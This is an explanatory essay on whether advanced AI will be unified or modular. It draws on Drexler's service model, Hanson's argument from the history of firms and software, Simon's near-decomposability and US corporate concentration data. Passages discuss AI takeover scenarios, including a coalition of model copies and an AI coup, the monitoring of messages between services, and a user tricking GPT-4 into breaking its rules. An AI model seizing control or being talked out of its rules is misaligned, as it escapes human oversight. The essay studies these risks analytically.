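# Do past patterns of software and business apply to advanced AI, or will it be one unified system?

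## The claim, the reply and where the dispute began

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Forecasters disagree about how such a system would be structured. Many people who worry about AI picture a single system that uses the same machinery to plan, write software, design machines and deal with people. Others picture something closer to an economy, in which many specialised systems from many suppliers use one another's work. The answer affects how dangerous advanced AI might be, because a supervisor can watch and limit what passes between separate parts more easily than what happens inside one of them.

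In a blog post of 14 February 2019, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University complained that people concerned with AI risk too often treat the history of software and business as irrelevant, because they expect AI to be a "unified thing without much internal structure". He replied that people have held similar expectations about companies and computer programs before, and were badly wrong about both. He argued that forecasts of AI should start from that record.

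### Terms

A system has internal structure when it divides into parts that interact more within themselves than with one another. A module is a part that people can build, understand or replace largely on its own. An interface is the agreed way for modules to interact, and it hides each module's inner workings from the others. For example, an online shop may use an outside company to handle card payments. The shop's program sends an amount and a card number, and gets back an approval or a refusal. The payment company can rewrite the software that produces that answer without the shop's programmers needing to know. A firm, meaning a business that produces things under a single management, has a similar relationship with its suppliers. They agree by contract on what will arrive, when and at what price, and each supplier runs its own factory.

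Most current AI uses neural networks, which are made differently. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine what it does. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished network performs its task although nobody specified the steps, and no labels show what each weight does. To many observers, this looks like software without modules.

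When Hanson wrote, a network typically did one job, such as translating text or recognising faces. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, later introduced the term foundation model for a model that developers train once on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that performed passably on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do.

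The meaning of "agent" has also shifted a little. Today it usually means an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. In the 2019 dispute, writers on AI risk often used it to mean a system with open-ended goals of its own, which would keep acting in the world to advance them.

### Drexler's services

Hanson wrote his post in response to a report of about 210 pages by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) aimed to replace the picture that then dominated discussion of AI risk, in which one agent learns to improve its own design and does so repeatedly until it far exceeds human ability.

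Drexler's alternative starts from the tasks people do to improve AI, such as inventing training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, one after another. Each gain speeds up the rest, so progress accelerates, possibly very fast. This happens through a research process with many separate tools, so no single system has to rewrite itself. Drexler had made a similar change in his work on nanotechnology. He first described it in terms of machines that copy themselves, and later recommended factories in which no single machine could do so. Peter McCluskey (2019) drew this parallel in *Drexler on AI Risk*.

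Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defined the term more tightly in a summary that shares the report's title, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He wrote that a service is bounded in what it delivers, the resources it uses and the time it takes. Drexler argued that a system can have broad knowledge without broad ambitions, and his favourite example was translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but its job is still to turn one text into another and stop. A developer who optimised it for quality and efficiency would have no reason to let it use computation for anything else.

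The word "comprehensive" answers an obvious worry, that a set of bounded services would always leave some task uncovered. Making a new service is itself a task, and so it can be a service too. Drexler listed what it would involve:

- interpreting what people ask for, and asking them to clarify;
- suggesting designs;
- building and testing systems;
- monitoring them in use and upgrading them.

When a new need comes up, these services together meet it by training a new system or combining old ones. The collection as a whole is therefore general, although no single member has to be.

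Drexler distinguished learning from competence to answer a possible further objection, that a general intelligence must be able to learn anything and so must always keep its capacity to learn. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for doing difficult things well. An expert who lost the ability to form new long-term memories could go on solving hard problems, and we would still call them intelligent. The two abilities nearly always occur together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system, fixing its weights and then releasing it. Even a system trained by reinforcement, with a reward signal shaping its behaviour, keeps its skill when the rewards stop.

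Drexler used self-driving cars to illustrate the practical advantages of this separation. Tesla was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If *N* such cars send their driving data to one development centre, they gather a given amount in 1/*N* of the time a single car would need, and each car's share of the training cost also falls to 1/*N*. If the centre promptly corrects each new kind of error, the chance that any particular car will encounter it is at most about 1/*N*. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. The centre can also test each version before release, and the software then stays fixed while in use. Drexler valued this for safety as well as cost, because fixed software is easier to predict and the power to create new abilities stays in a development process that people can inspect.

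Drexler stressed that much of this comes from ordinary software engineering. Programmers define each part of a large system by what it provides and how other parts call on it, then decide separately how to make it work. Drexler described this as turning the usual analysis of AI inside out. Engineers start with a desired behaviour and ask how to implement it, whereas people studying a hypothetical superintelligence start with a system and ask how it will behave. Engineers usually implement the behaviour by combining more specialised components, some of which only coordinate the others. Drexler expected these principles to hold at superhuman levels of ability too, and the resulting architecture to be "neither atomized nor monolithic".

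Drexler thought critics went wrong by starting from a universal mind and asking how anyone would divide it. Engineers mostly create structure by putting components together. A self-driving car that converses with its passengers contains vision, planning and speech recognition because its builders combined them. Drexler accepted that neural networks were black boxes and might stay so, but he thought people could still control what information each component received and read what it passed on.

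Drexler meant the model both as a description of where AI development was heading and as advice on how to keep it safe, though he did not think following the advice would guarantee safety. He saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, and warned that closely coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

### An older quarrel

The argument appealed to Hanson because he had been making a related one for more than ten years. In 2008 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk with whom he then shared a blog, had debated whether a single AI project might suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it might. He argued that at some point an AI becomes able to keep improving itself and its ability then rises sharply, which the two of them called "foom". He thought this would be dangerous even if it took two years rather than a week. He held that intelligence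 depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights, which a small group could have. He also doubted that AI projects could gain much by trading what their systems had learned, because two AIs that each see an apple and independently form a concept of it are in effect thinking in different languages.

Hanson's reply, in *Shared AI Wins* (2008), drew on the history of technology. New technologies begin in a wide variety of styles, such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail, and then settle on a few standards, after which competitors mostly work on smaller variations. People who start from scratch rarely beat groups with enough common standards to share improvements. Hanson added that a mind, like a cell or a developed economy, needs a great deal of content as well as a good design. He did not think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture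 would produce human-level intelligence.

That debate was about innovation lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. In 2019, Hanson still thought that progress rarely comes in a few large steps. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he pointed out that the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and that the most cited papers account for a relatively small share of academic citations. He suggested that intelligence consists largely of having many tools, none of them fully general, and so should also improve in many small steps.

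Drexler's report raised a separate issue that Hanson called task lumpiness, the extent to which one system can do many tasks more efficiently than several systems could. Task lumpiness can vary independently of how suddenly AI improves. A long series of small improvements might end in one system that does everything, and a sudden breakthrough might produce a set of separate tools. An opponent of foom therefore still had to ask whether efficiency would favor combining many tasks in one AI system, and Hanson's post addressed that question.

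### Hanson's argument

He quoted three readers who had doubts about the report. McCluskey, a blogger who liked much of the report, suspected that modularity matters less in machine learning than in ordinary programming. Shah expected that once anyone could build a unified agent, it would outperform a collection of services, because networks that learn a whole task from raw input to final output had tended to beat more structured designs. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He allowed that such an agent might have modules of its own, learned rather than designed.

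Hanson thought that these critics agreed with Drexler more than they disagreed. All of them accepted that people can see and control the interfaces between services more easily than the insides of those services. They disagreed about efficiency, because the critics believed that some large bundles of tasks would be much more efficient to keep within one system. The critics also believed that a system that large could do great harm if it had the wrong values.

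This worry was familiar to economists. Marx and Engels had predicted that capitalism would put each industry under a dominant monopolist, and that the monopolists would merge into a few firms that ran everything. Business scholars study the part of that prediction that rests on efficiency as a firm's choice to "make or buy" what it needs. A firm does better to make a thing itself when the work must be closely coordinated with the firm's central decisions, or when a workable contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, Hanson wrote, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge. He added that anyone who fears very large suppliers of AI should want to remove the other things that favour large technology firms, such as patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes that fall on exchanges between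 firms but not within them.

Hanson did not set his case out in steps, but it comes down to four premises.

1. People have greatly overestimated how easily huge firms arise.
2. Novices greatly overestimate how easily anyone can build large software systems without structure.
3. Advanced AI resembles firms and software closely enough for the same pattern to carry over.
4. The lack of visible structure in current machine learning is weak evidence about systems of far greater ability and scope.

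Hanson concluded that advanced AI will probably have many parts. He did not say that a unified system was impossible, and he did not dispute that some tasks belong together. But he thought that people who expected a unified system had failed to consider the past cases in which others expected the same. He attributed this partly to the way people think about distant things.

Hanson gave little support in the post itself for the claim that AI resembles older systems. In the comments, McCluskey doubted that attitudes to big business explained much, and suggested that the disagreement was really about whether the past patterns of large software systems were relevant. Hanson replied that biological, business and software systems had all shown similar patterns, which made it very plausible that AI would show them too.

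Hanson granted that the new machine learning systems seemed to have less visible or understandable structure than the ones they had replaced, and that this impressed many people. But he wrote that even the best of them had a lot of structure, and that much larger systems would need a lot more. Integration had risen and fallen many times in particular kinds of system, and he did not think these changes revealed much about any long-run trend towards integration everywhere.

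## What "one unified system" can mean

Hanson objected to the expectation that AI will be one unified thing, but a system can be unified in at least five ways. Each example in this list is unified in only one of them.

- *Network.* A neural network is unified when its units do not fall into groups that work largely on their own. A small network that reads handwritten postcodes may be like this. It does a single task as one component of a sorting machine, it pursues no goals, and many postal companies own copies.
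- *Tasks.* A model is unified in tasks when it does many different jobs. Imagine a language model with clearly separate parts for grammar, arithmetic and law. Thousands of companies each run their own altered version of it inside larger software, for their own purposes.
- *Assembly.* A product is unified in assembly when one deployed system does the whole job, without passing work among several. A free translation app might contain a single network and nothing else of importance. That network could still have a separate part for each language.
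- *Goals.* Many copies of a system are unified in goals when they pursue the same ends and share their memories. Suppose that charities in fifty countries each own a copy of a system that watches for illegal logging. Each copy combines separate programs for cameras, maps and reports, but all of them work to protect the same forests and pool their records.
- *Ownership.* One company may own a chess program, a spam filter and a weather model that have nothing else in common.

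People easily confuse these meanings because they nearly always coincide in a person, who has one brain, one body, one memory and one set of aims. They can separate in software, which is already a problem for lawyers who want to know which AI caused a harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AI systems can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like a single agent is often a group of running copies of several different models.

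### Measuring internal structure

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the idea of internal structure precise in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through, with good but imperfect insulation between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles.

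Two rooms, A and B, have two cubicles each. The four cubicles form a square in which A1 and B2 each touch both A2 and B1. The table gives made-up values for the flow of heat between each pair of cubicles. Each number is how many degrees per hour one cubicle's temperature moves towards the other's for every degree of difference between them.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
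| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.02 |
| B1 | 0.02 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | – |

Following Simon's rule, the value is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that do not touch. The large values sit in two blocks along the diagonal, and no value outside the blocks exceeds 0.02. Simon called this upper limit epsilon. The smaller epsilon is compared with the values inside the blocks, the more cleanly the system divides.

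Suppose A1 starts at 30 degrees, A2 at 20, B1 at 10 and B2 at 20. At first, A1 loses 10 degrees an hour to A2 (a 10-degree difference times 1). It loses only 0.4 degrees an hour to B1 (a 20-degree difference times 0.02), although B1 is much colder. After three hours, both cubicles in room A are at about 24.4 degrees and both in room B are at about 15.6 degrees. The two rooms take far longer to even out with each other, but after four days every cubicle is within about 0.1 degrees of 20.

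Simon concluded that each part of a system of this kind behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and depends only on their aggregate behavior over a long one. For example, once the cubicles in each room have reached the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature throughout the building.

If every 0.02 in the table were replaced with 1, differences between the rooms would disappear about as fast as differences within them, and there would be no reason to group A1 with A2 instead of with B1. The architect's plan might still show two rooms, but the building would no longer have two parts in Simon's sense. Internal structure is therefore a matter of degree, and a diagram of a system's components is not enough to establish that the system has such structure.

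Simon found the same pattern in organisations, where two people in one department usually deal with each other more than with people elsewhere. He also found it in economies, where the price of a good depends mostly on the prices of a few others. He made one exception, for consumers, whose spending connects strongly to almost every industry. A foundation model that every component of an AI product relies on might be a similar exception, since a change to it would affect all of them.

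Simon thought that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are rare in nature, partly because complex things form faster out of stable smaller ones. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, found this a little optimistic. Real systems also have connections that cut across their main divisions, and the effects of these are hard to predict because they are not proportional to their causes. Cilliers suggested that complex systems might be decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. A weak connection can therefore occasionally matter a great deal, as when a small fault in one component brings down an entire service.

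Near-decomposability is also a weaker condition than modularity, because a system can divide into weakly linked parts that nobody designed or has yet found.

### Two kinds of lumpiness

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson distinguishes task lumpiness from innovation lumpiness, a distinction that fits only some of these senses. Task lumpiness is about whether it is efficient, at a given time, to combine tasks in one system. Suppose separate systems for translation and for drafting contracts would cost 80 each. If a single system could do both jobs equally well for 120, buyers would save 40 by using it. If it cost 200, the two separate systems would be cheaper. Task lumpiness therefore affects whether AI will be unified in tasks, and often whether it will be unified in assembly.

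Innovation lumpiness concerns how costs reached their current level. The cost of the combined system might have fallen from 1,000 to 120 after one discovery, or through a hundred small improvements over twenty years. Combining the tasks saves 40 in either case. But a single large step could give one project a long lead over all the others, so innovation lumpiness matters mostly for ownership.

The two can also occur together. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) that they do in foundation models, because developers can spread the high cost of training a model across almost every task in the economy.

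### The 2023 argument about GPT-4

Barnett's post appeared a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. He thought Drexler had neglected foundation models but had got other things right, in particular by expecting millions of AIs instead of "one huge system that acts as a unified entity". One commenter disagreed, writing that Yudkowsky looked right on this question and that Drexler and Hanson looked wrong.

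Both of them accepted that GPT-4 ran as many copies. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had always expected a powerful AI to copy itself. In his stories, the copies coordinate so well that it makes more sense to think of them as one big agent than as a society. The two disagreed about whether GPT-4 was moving in that direction, which depended on several separate claims.

The commenter argued mainly that the copies had the same values because they came from the same training, and that differences in their instructions would probably matter less as the systems became more powerful. Companies were already trying to put values into the weights, which every copy would share. Barnett thought it important that a copy's values could vary with its instructions. Another participant gave an example that supports Barnett's view. A user could trick GPT-4 into breaking its own rules, but a fresh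 session that was shown the resulting text without the trick could recognise the violation. The two copies had identical weights but behaved differently because they had received different text. This is good evidence about how copies behave, but it does not settle whether two copies with long-term goals would want different things.

They agreed that the copies had the same memories, but "memory" here can mean what a model learned in training or what happened in a conversation. All copies of GPT-4 shared what training had put into the weights, and an update from OpenAI reached all of them, but the contents of a conversation stayed in that conversation. One participant noted that if a user moved a piece of code from one session to another, the new session had only the code to work from. Unlike the copies in the logging example, GPT-4's copies did not pool what happened to each of them.

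The commenter saw no factions among the copies, but conceded that this was trivially true in 2023, when language models did little as agents. The commenter also asked what could divide the copies, and doubted that different instructions would be enough. Barnett answered that nobody had yet observed groups of GPT-4 copies coordinating, so any claim about their politics was speculative. He expected that if a future version took over the world, it would do so as a coalition of millions of copies.

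Simon's test helps show why the lack of conflict proved little. Copies that exchange nothing are perfectly decomposable, because every cell of the table that connects them is zero. They neither conflict nor cooperate, yet they can all make the same mistake at the same moment because they have the same weights. Another participant raised this as a safety problem. Engineers often protect a system by adding spare components, but this works only if the components tend to fail at different times. An army that relied on many copies of one model would have less protection against an AI coup than one that used several unrelated models. Simon's table measures only interaction, but similarity can also make a population of AIs dangerous.

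The commenter objected to Drexler himself for picturing an economy of AI services that people would combine like products and software. "Instead we have three big labs with three big foundation models," the commenter said. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was not very modular, but replied that a human assistant can be highly general too, and human work is still divided into jobs. The commenter allowed that millions of different adaptations of the largest models, owned by different companies, would look somewhat like Drexler's forecast. Something similar was happening with smaller models such as Llama and Falcon, but the commenter did not expect it with the largest.

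Finally, Barnett argued that GPT-4 was exactly the type of bounded service Drexler had described, because it did not plot with its other copies to achieve long-term goals. The commenter thought this reflected OpenAI's business strategy, which could change, and revealed little about the model. The commenter was right about the direction of the market. Developers now sell their models as agents, and Arbel and colleagues expect millions of agents to act throughout the economy very soon. But an agent that works for a day on one customer's software and then stops is still a bounded service, so the spread of agents does not by itself make them a single actor.

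The commenter accused Barnett of switching from an ambitious meaning of "unified entity" to a modest one. Barnett denied changing his position but admitted that the term was somewhat ambiguous. Much of the argument came from that ambiguity. The commenter had strong evidence that GPT-4 was unified in tasks and that its copies had a common origin, and drew a conclusion about goals from it. That conclusion follows only if training also gives a model aims firm enough to survive a million different sets of instructions. Neither side had evidence on that point, though both were open to making forecasts they could check later.

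### Owners, hosts and users

Another participant in the discussion thought people had misread Drexler as predicting many AI companies, and remembered him saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Barnett agreed that Drexler's model allowed for highly concentrated development, and thought that foundation models made it nearly certain. A single owner would therefore not be evidence against Drexler. It would be evidence against Hanson if the cause was that one large supplier was more efficient than many, because he expected efficiency to favour smaller firms in most cases.

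Barnett later distinguished three kinds of concentration in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (2024). Development is concentrated if a few organisations build all the best models, hosting is concentrated if a few organisations run those models for customers, and control is concentrated if a few people, or one AI, decide what the models do. At the time, he thought that development was becoming concentrated, that hosting was probably following, and that control was still spread among many users. He also argued that the fear of one misaligned AI taking over the world depends on concentrated control, and that concentrated development alone does not make such a takeover likely.

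A reader objected that these form a chain, because whoever has the models and the computers can cut everybody else off. The reader expected them to do so once AI began to advance very quickly. Barnett compared the situation to renting a server from Amazon. The company could take its machines back, but it depends on the rental fees and cannot use all the machines itself, so customers decide what runs on them. Contracts and law could protect users of AI as they protect bank deposits. He admitted that control might be more concentrated than it had seemed, for example if a government nationalised AI.

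The analogy is reasonable for a company that needs its customers. It is weaker for a company that could earn more by using its AI internally than by offering it to the public, and the reader was worried about a time when that might be true. The owner could give every copy the same instructions within hours. Common ownership therefore makes common goals much easier to impose, though it doesn't guarantee them.

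### Hard cases

The table applies the five senses to cases in which people's intuitions tend to conflict.

| Case | Network | Tasks | Assembly | Goals | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human brain | No: it has specialised regions | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes: one person |
| A large corporation | No: it has departments | Only as a whole | No | Partly | One management, often many shareholders |
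| A million copies of one model under different instructions | Depends on the model | Yes | No | Disputed | Often one developer, with many users |
| A network that activates only some of its parts | Unclear | Usually | Yes | Yes, if it has goals | Usually |
| One company running many models | No | Not necessarily | No | Not necessarily | Yes |

The brain is the usual model for a unified agent, although it has much internal structure. So AI could be unified in tasks and goals even if its networks had many separate parts. Unity of goals is also a matter of degree. Barnett's critic called a human being a classic example of a monolithic agent, but added that humans have more internal conflict than ChatGPT does.

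A corporation is close to the opposite case. Its departments resemble Simon's rooms about as closely as anything in social life does, yet it can sign a contract, pursue a strategy for decades and do serious harm. Anyone who hopes that dividing AI into parts will make it safe has to explain why the parts could not cooperate in the same way. Drexler answered that people can inspect and limit what passes between them. That gives some protection, provided someone inspects the messages and can understand them.

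Some large language models contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them on each piece of text, which saves computation. Whether these sub-networks count as modules under Simon's test depends on how strongly they affect one another. They could be tightly linked even if most are idle at any moment, because training adjusts them together and the output of some becomes the input for others further on. Such a network supports Hanson's remark about the structure in existing systems only if its sub-networks turn out to interact weakly.

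### What Hanson's critics claimed

The three critics Hanson quoted did not all have the same kind of unity in mind. Shah's prediction about a "monolithic AGI agent" concerned unity of assembly and tasks and, because he was writing about an agent, to some extent goals. His examples, such as computer vision, support unity of assembly within a single field. They do not show that one system will do best across all fields, or what structure forms inside a network during training.

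Ngo's point about efficiency concerned tasks. He argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that if many services need similar abilities, merging them would probably be more efficient. He also thought that insisting on modules whose roles and connections people can understand would be very uncompetitive. McCluskey was tempted, by analogy with people, to expect a unified agent to be more visionary and more eager to improve. This is closest to the sense of "unified" that concerns goals. He had doubts about modularity but did not suggest that it would disappear.

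None of them claimed that advanced AI would have no structure. Ngo expected agents to overtake services partly because they would have "more efficient internal structure". Even Yudkowsky, in a 2017 Facebook comment that Barnett's critic quoted, imagined a dangerous AI as a set of neural networks that work on a picture of the world built by other networks, with researchers pleased to see several components improving at once. Hanson himself complained only of people who expect a system "without much" structure. The critics mostly expected an advanced AI to acquire its structure in training, in a form that people could not easily read or take apart. In the firms and programs that Hanson had in mind, people had drawn most of the boundaries.

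## The prediction of giant firms and what happened

Hanson's first premise was that people have greatly overestimated how easily huge firms arise. This is mostly about unity of ownership, though a firm that makes everything it needs also brings many tasks under one management. Hanson said Marx and Engels made this mistake. Some of their followers went further.

### From large firms to a single firm

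Karl Marx explained the mechanism in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). Firms compete by selling cheaply. Producing on a larger scale lets each worker produce more, so large firms can undersell small ones and beat them. The minimum size a firm needs to survive in an industry keeps rising, and small owners crowd into trades that large-scale industry has not yet reached. Credit speeds up the process by putting other people's savings behind the winners. Mergers speed it up even more, because they need no new wealth. Marx remarked that the world would still have no railways if it had waited for a few private fortunes to grow large enough to build one.

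According to Marx, the merging of capital would reach its limit in an industry when all the capital there had fused into one, and in a whole society when a single capitalist or company owned everything. He gave no date for either. He also saw forces working against merger, since families divide their property and new firms split off from old ones, but he thought the pull towards merger was stronger than it had ever been.

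Friedrich Engels made a more definite prediction in *Socialism Utopian and Scientific*. He described how the large producers in an industry form a trust, which decides how much they will all make and at what price. Trusts tend to break up when business is bad, and he thought this would push their members into a closer union, until the whole industry became "one gigantic joint-stock company". His example was the English alkali trade, which supplied soda to makers of soap and glass. In 1890, 48 large works merged into one company with a capital of £6 million. Engels did not expect such companies to stay in private hands, because he thought no nation would put up with them and the state would have to take over production.

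The German socialist Karl Kautsky expected the whole economy to reach Marx's second limit and become "one colossal undertaking" under a single master. The economist Ludwig von Mises quoted the passage in *The Marxian Theory of Concentration*.

In *The State and Revolution*, written in 1917, Vladimir Lenin expected that after a revolution all of society would become "a single office and a single factory", with every citizen an employee of the state. He thought capitalism had already made the necessary bookkeeping so simple that anyone who could read, write receipts and do basic arithmetic could do it. He treated the work of engineers and other trained specialists as a separate question, and expected them to carry on under new masters. He called this factory discipline a necessary step but "by no means our ideal".

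Lenin's single factory was a political project, so its history is poor evidence about where competition leads. It still illustrates the mistake Hanson had in mind, because Lenin assumed that an organisation of any size would be easy to run. This assumption later helped prompt the economist Ronald Coase to ask why there are limits to the size of firms.

### What became of the mergers

Around 1900, mergers in the United States seemed to be proving Engels right. In *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904* (1985), the historian Naomi Lamoreaux counted more than 1,800 firms that disappeared into mergers with their competitors during those years. Of the 93 merged companies whose market shares she could trace, 72 controlled at least 40% of their industry and 42 controlled at least 70%.

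Many of the giant firms later lost ground. The largest, U.S. Steel, made about two-thirds of American steel when J. P. Morgan put it together in 1901, and well under half by the late 1920s. It is a better test of Engels's prediction than Standard Oil, because the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and nobody knows how long it would otherwise have kept its position. The Court refused to break up U.S. Steel in 1920, and the company lost market share to rivals.

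The United Alkali Company, the merged business Engels used as his example, relied mainly on an old and dirty chemical process. Brunner Mond, a competitor that had stayed out of the merger, used a newer, cheaper process and did better. In 1926 the two companies joined two others to form Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), which dominated British alkali production for decades. So one company did come to control most of the industry, 36 years after Engels thought it had. But ICI split itself in two in 1993, and a Dutch company bought what remained of the original business in 2008.

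In the 1960s, American conglomerates tried a different kind of merger, buying businesses in unrelated industries on the theory that good managers could run anything. ITT, originally a telephone company, acquired more than 300 companies, among them a hotel chain, an insurer, a bakery and a car rental firm. ITT split into three companies in 1995. In *From Competitive Advantage to Corporate Strategy* (1987), the business scholar Michael Porter followed 33 large American companies from 1950 to 1986 and found that, on average, they had sold or closed more than half of the businesses they had bought in industries new to them.

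A commenter on Hanson's post suggested that firms make such purchases even when they are inefficient because growth increases the power and wealth of managers, who decide whether the firm grows. The same motive could lead an AI company to expand beyond its most efficient size, at least until its investors objected.

Conglomerates are the closest business precedent for one system that does many unrelated jobs, so their record is some evidence against high task lumpiness. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an insurer and a bakery under one conglomerate share little beyond a head office, while a foundation model uses many of the same learned abilities for every task.

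### A century of tax records

We can't learn much about the whole economy from the fate of a few famous mergers. The best economy-wide evidence comes from *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), for which Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann digitised tables that the US tax authorities had published every year since 1918. The tables group corporations by size without naming them, and give the number of corporations in each group along with their total assets, sales or income.

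To find the share of the top 1%, a researcher has to estimate how much of a band belongs to it. For example, in an economy of 1,000 corporations with total assets of $800 million, the top 1% is ten firms. If the highest band contains six firms with $400 million and the next contains 20 firms with $200 million, the simplest method counts all of the highest band and adds a fifth of the next band's assets, $40 million, for the other four firms. The top 1% then holds $440 million, or 55% of the total. Kwon and colleagues mainly used a more refined method that fits a curve to firm sizes, but the two methods gave almost identical results.

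The top 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. The share held by the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. The top 1%'s share of sales also rose, from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. The table gives the top 1%'s average share of assets in three decades, for the whole economy and some of its main sectors.

| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
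| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Concentration rose mostly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mostly afterwards in services and trade. In farming, the top 1% of corporations still held less than half of corporate assets at the end of the period.

The United States had about 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1% grew from about 4,600 firms to about 58,000. An economy in which 58,000 firms own nearly everything is highly unequal, but it is far from having a single owner. The growing number of corporations could also partly explain the measured rise in concentration, since many tiny new companies would move more firms into the top 1% without any large firm growing. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by measuring the top 1% against only the top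 10%, and by following a fixed number of firms, and concentration still rose. The trend is clearer in older records for manufacturing, where the 100 largest firms held around 20% of the sector's assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s.

Marx and Engels predicted something more extreme, which is best tested by looking at the very largest firms. Studies that follow only about 20 giant companies tend to find weaker trends. Similarly, in the average narrowly defined manufacturing industry, the share of the four largest firms hardly changed between 1963 and 1982, while the share of the 20 largest rose more. Kwon and colleagues cited an earlier economist's suggestion that being relatively large has benefits, but that people may exaggerate the advantages of being gigantic. If firms always gained from growing larger, as Marx's mechanism implies, the giants should have outgrown other large firms.

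Concentration is also different from market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices without losing its customers. The tax data count all of a company's business in the industry that brings in most of its revenue, even if it sells in dozens of markets. If a national chain opens a second hardware shop in a town that had only one, the chain's share of national sales goes up, but people in the town now have a choice. If market power had risen along with concentration, profits would probably have risen too. Instead, profits as a share of sales collapsed in the Depression, recovered in the 1940s, declined until the 1980s and have risen slightly since. The top 1% of corporations were more profitable than the rest, but the gap did not noticeably widen.

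Employment has concentrated much less than assets have. The largest 1% of firms by number of workers employed 55% of the workforce in 1979 and around 60% in the 2010s. Large firms produce more with relatively fewer people, so owning most of an economy's assets does not require managing most of its workers. Employment may be the better measure for Hanson's argument, since the difficulty of running a huge firm is largely getting many people to work together. But an AI company could avoid some of that difficulty by adding copies of a model instead of hiring staff.

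Hanson expected efficiency to favour smaller firms in most cases, so the causes of the long rise in concentration matter for his argument too. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of an earlier draft, attributes the trend mainly to economies of scale, meaning that the cost per unit falls as a firm produces more. Concentration rose most in industries that were investing heavily in research and information technology, and it was higher where firms had high fixed costs. Industries that concentrated faster also grew faster, which is hard to explain if large firms were simply inefficient monopolies. The researchers found no significant link between overall concentration and the number of antitrust cases or the budget for antitrust enforcement, though they accepted that a case could matter a great deal in a particular market. These findings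 are correlations, but they support Marx's mechanism more than Hanson's expectation.

One reader of Hanson's post argued that the American economy of the 1890s had poor workers, huge inequality and strongly concentrated firms, as Marx had predicted, and that unions and government later changed this. Hanson replied that concentration in 1890 was far lower than Marx had imagined, and that workers were better off than in 1800. The reader agreed that conditions had never become as extreme as Marx predicted, but thought 1890 looked bad compared with 1960. Hanson apparently took this as a comparison between 1960 and the present, and answered that concentration was now modestly higher.

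Hanson and the reader were both partly wrong. Kwon and colleagues knew of no reliable figures for the whole economy before 1918, so nobody can directly check how concentrated it was in 1890. But manufacturing became far more concentrated between 1909 and the 1970s, the decades in which the reader thought unions and government had reversed the trend. Hanson was right that Marx's extremes never arrived, but "modestly" is too weak a word for a rise of 20 percentage points since 1959 in the share of sales going to the top 1% of firms.

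The idea that large firms would come to dominate was also more respectable than Hanson's account suggests. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means started from it in a classic 1932 book, as Kwon, Zimmermann and Ma recalled in a shorter article with the same title as their paper. Berle and Means estimated that the 200 largest non-banking companies owned 49.2% of all non-banking corporate assets.

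After 1909, the 100 largest manufacturers more than doubled their share of assets, but almost no industry ended up with one owner, and no single owner took over the whole economy. Premise 1 therefore holds for the extreme prediction of single ownership but fails for the general trend toward concentration. For AI, this record is a reason to doubt that one company will own everything, but not a reason to expect many small suppliers.

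### AI developers

Economists have recently made an argument about AI companies that resembles Marx's. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can serve all the customers more cheaply than several can. A supplier spends a lot to train a model but little to answer each additional question with it.

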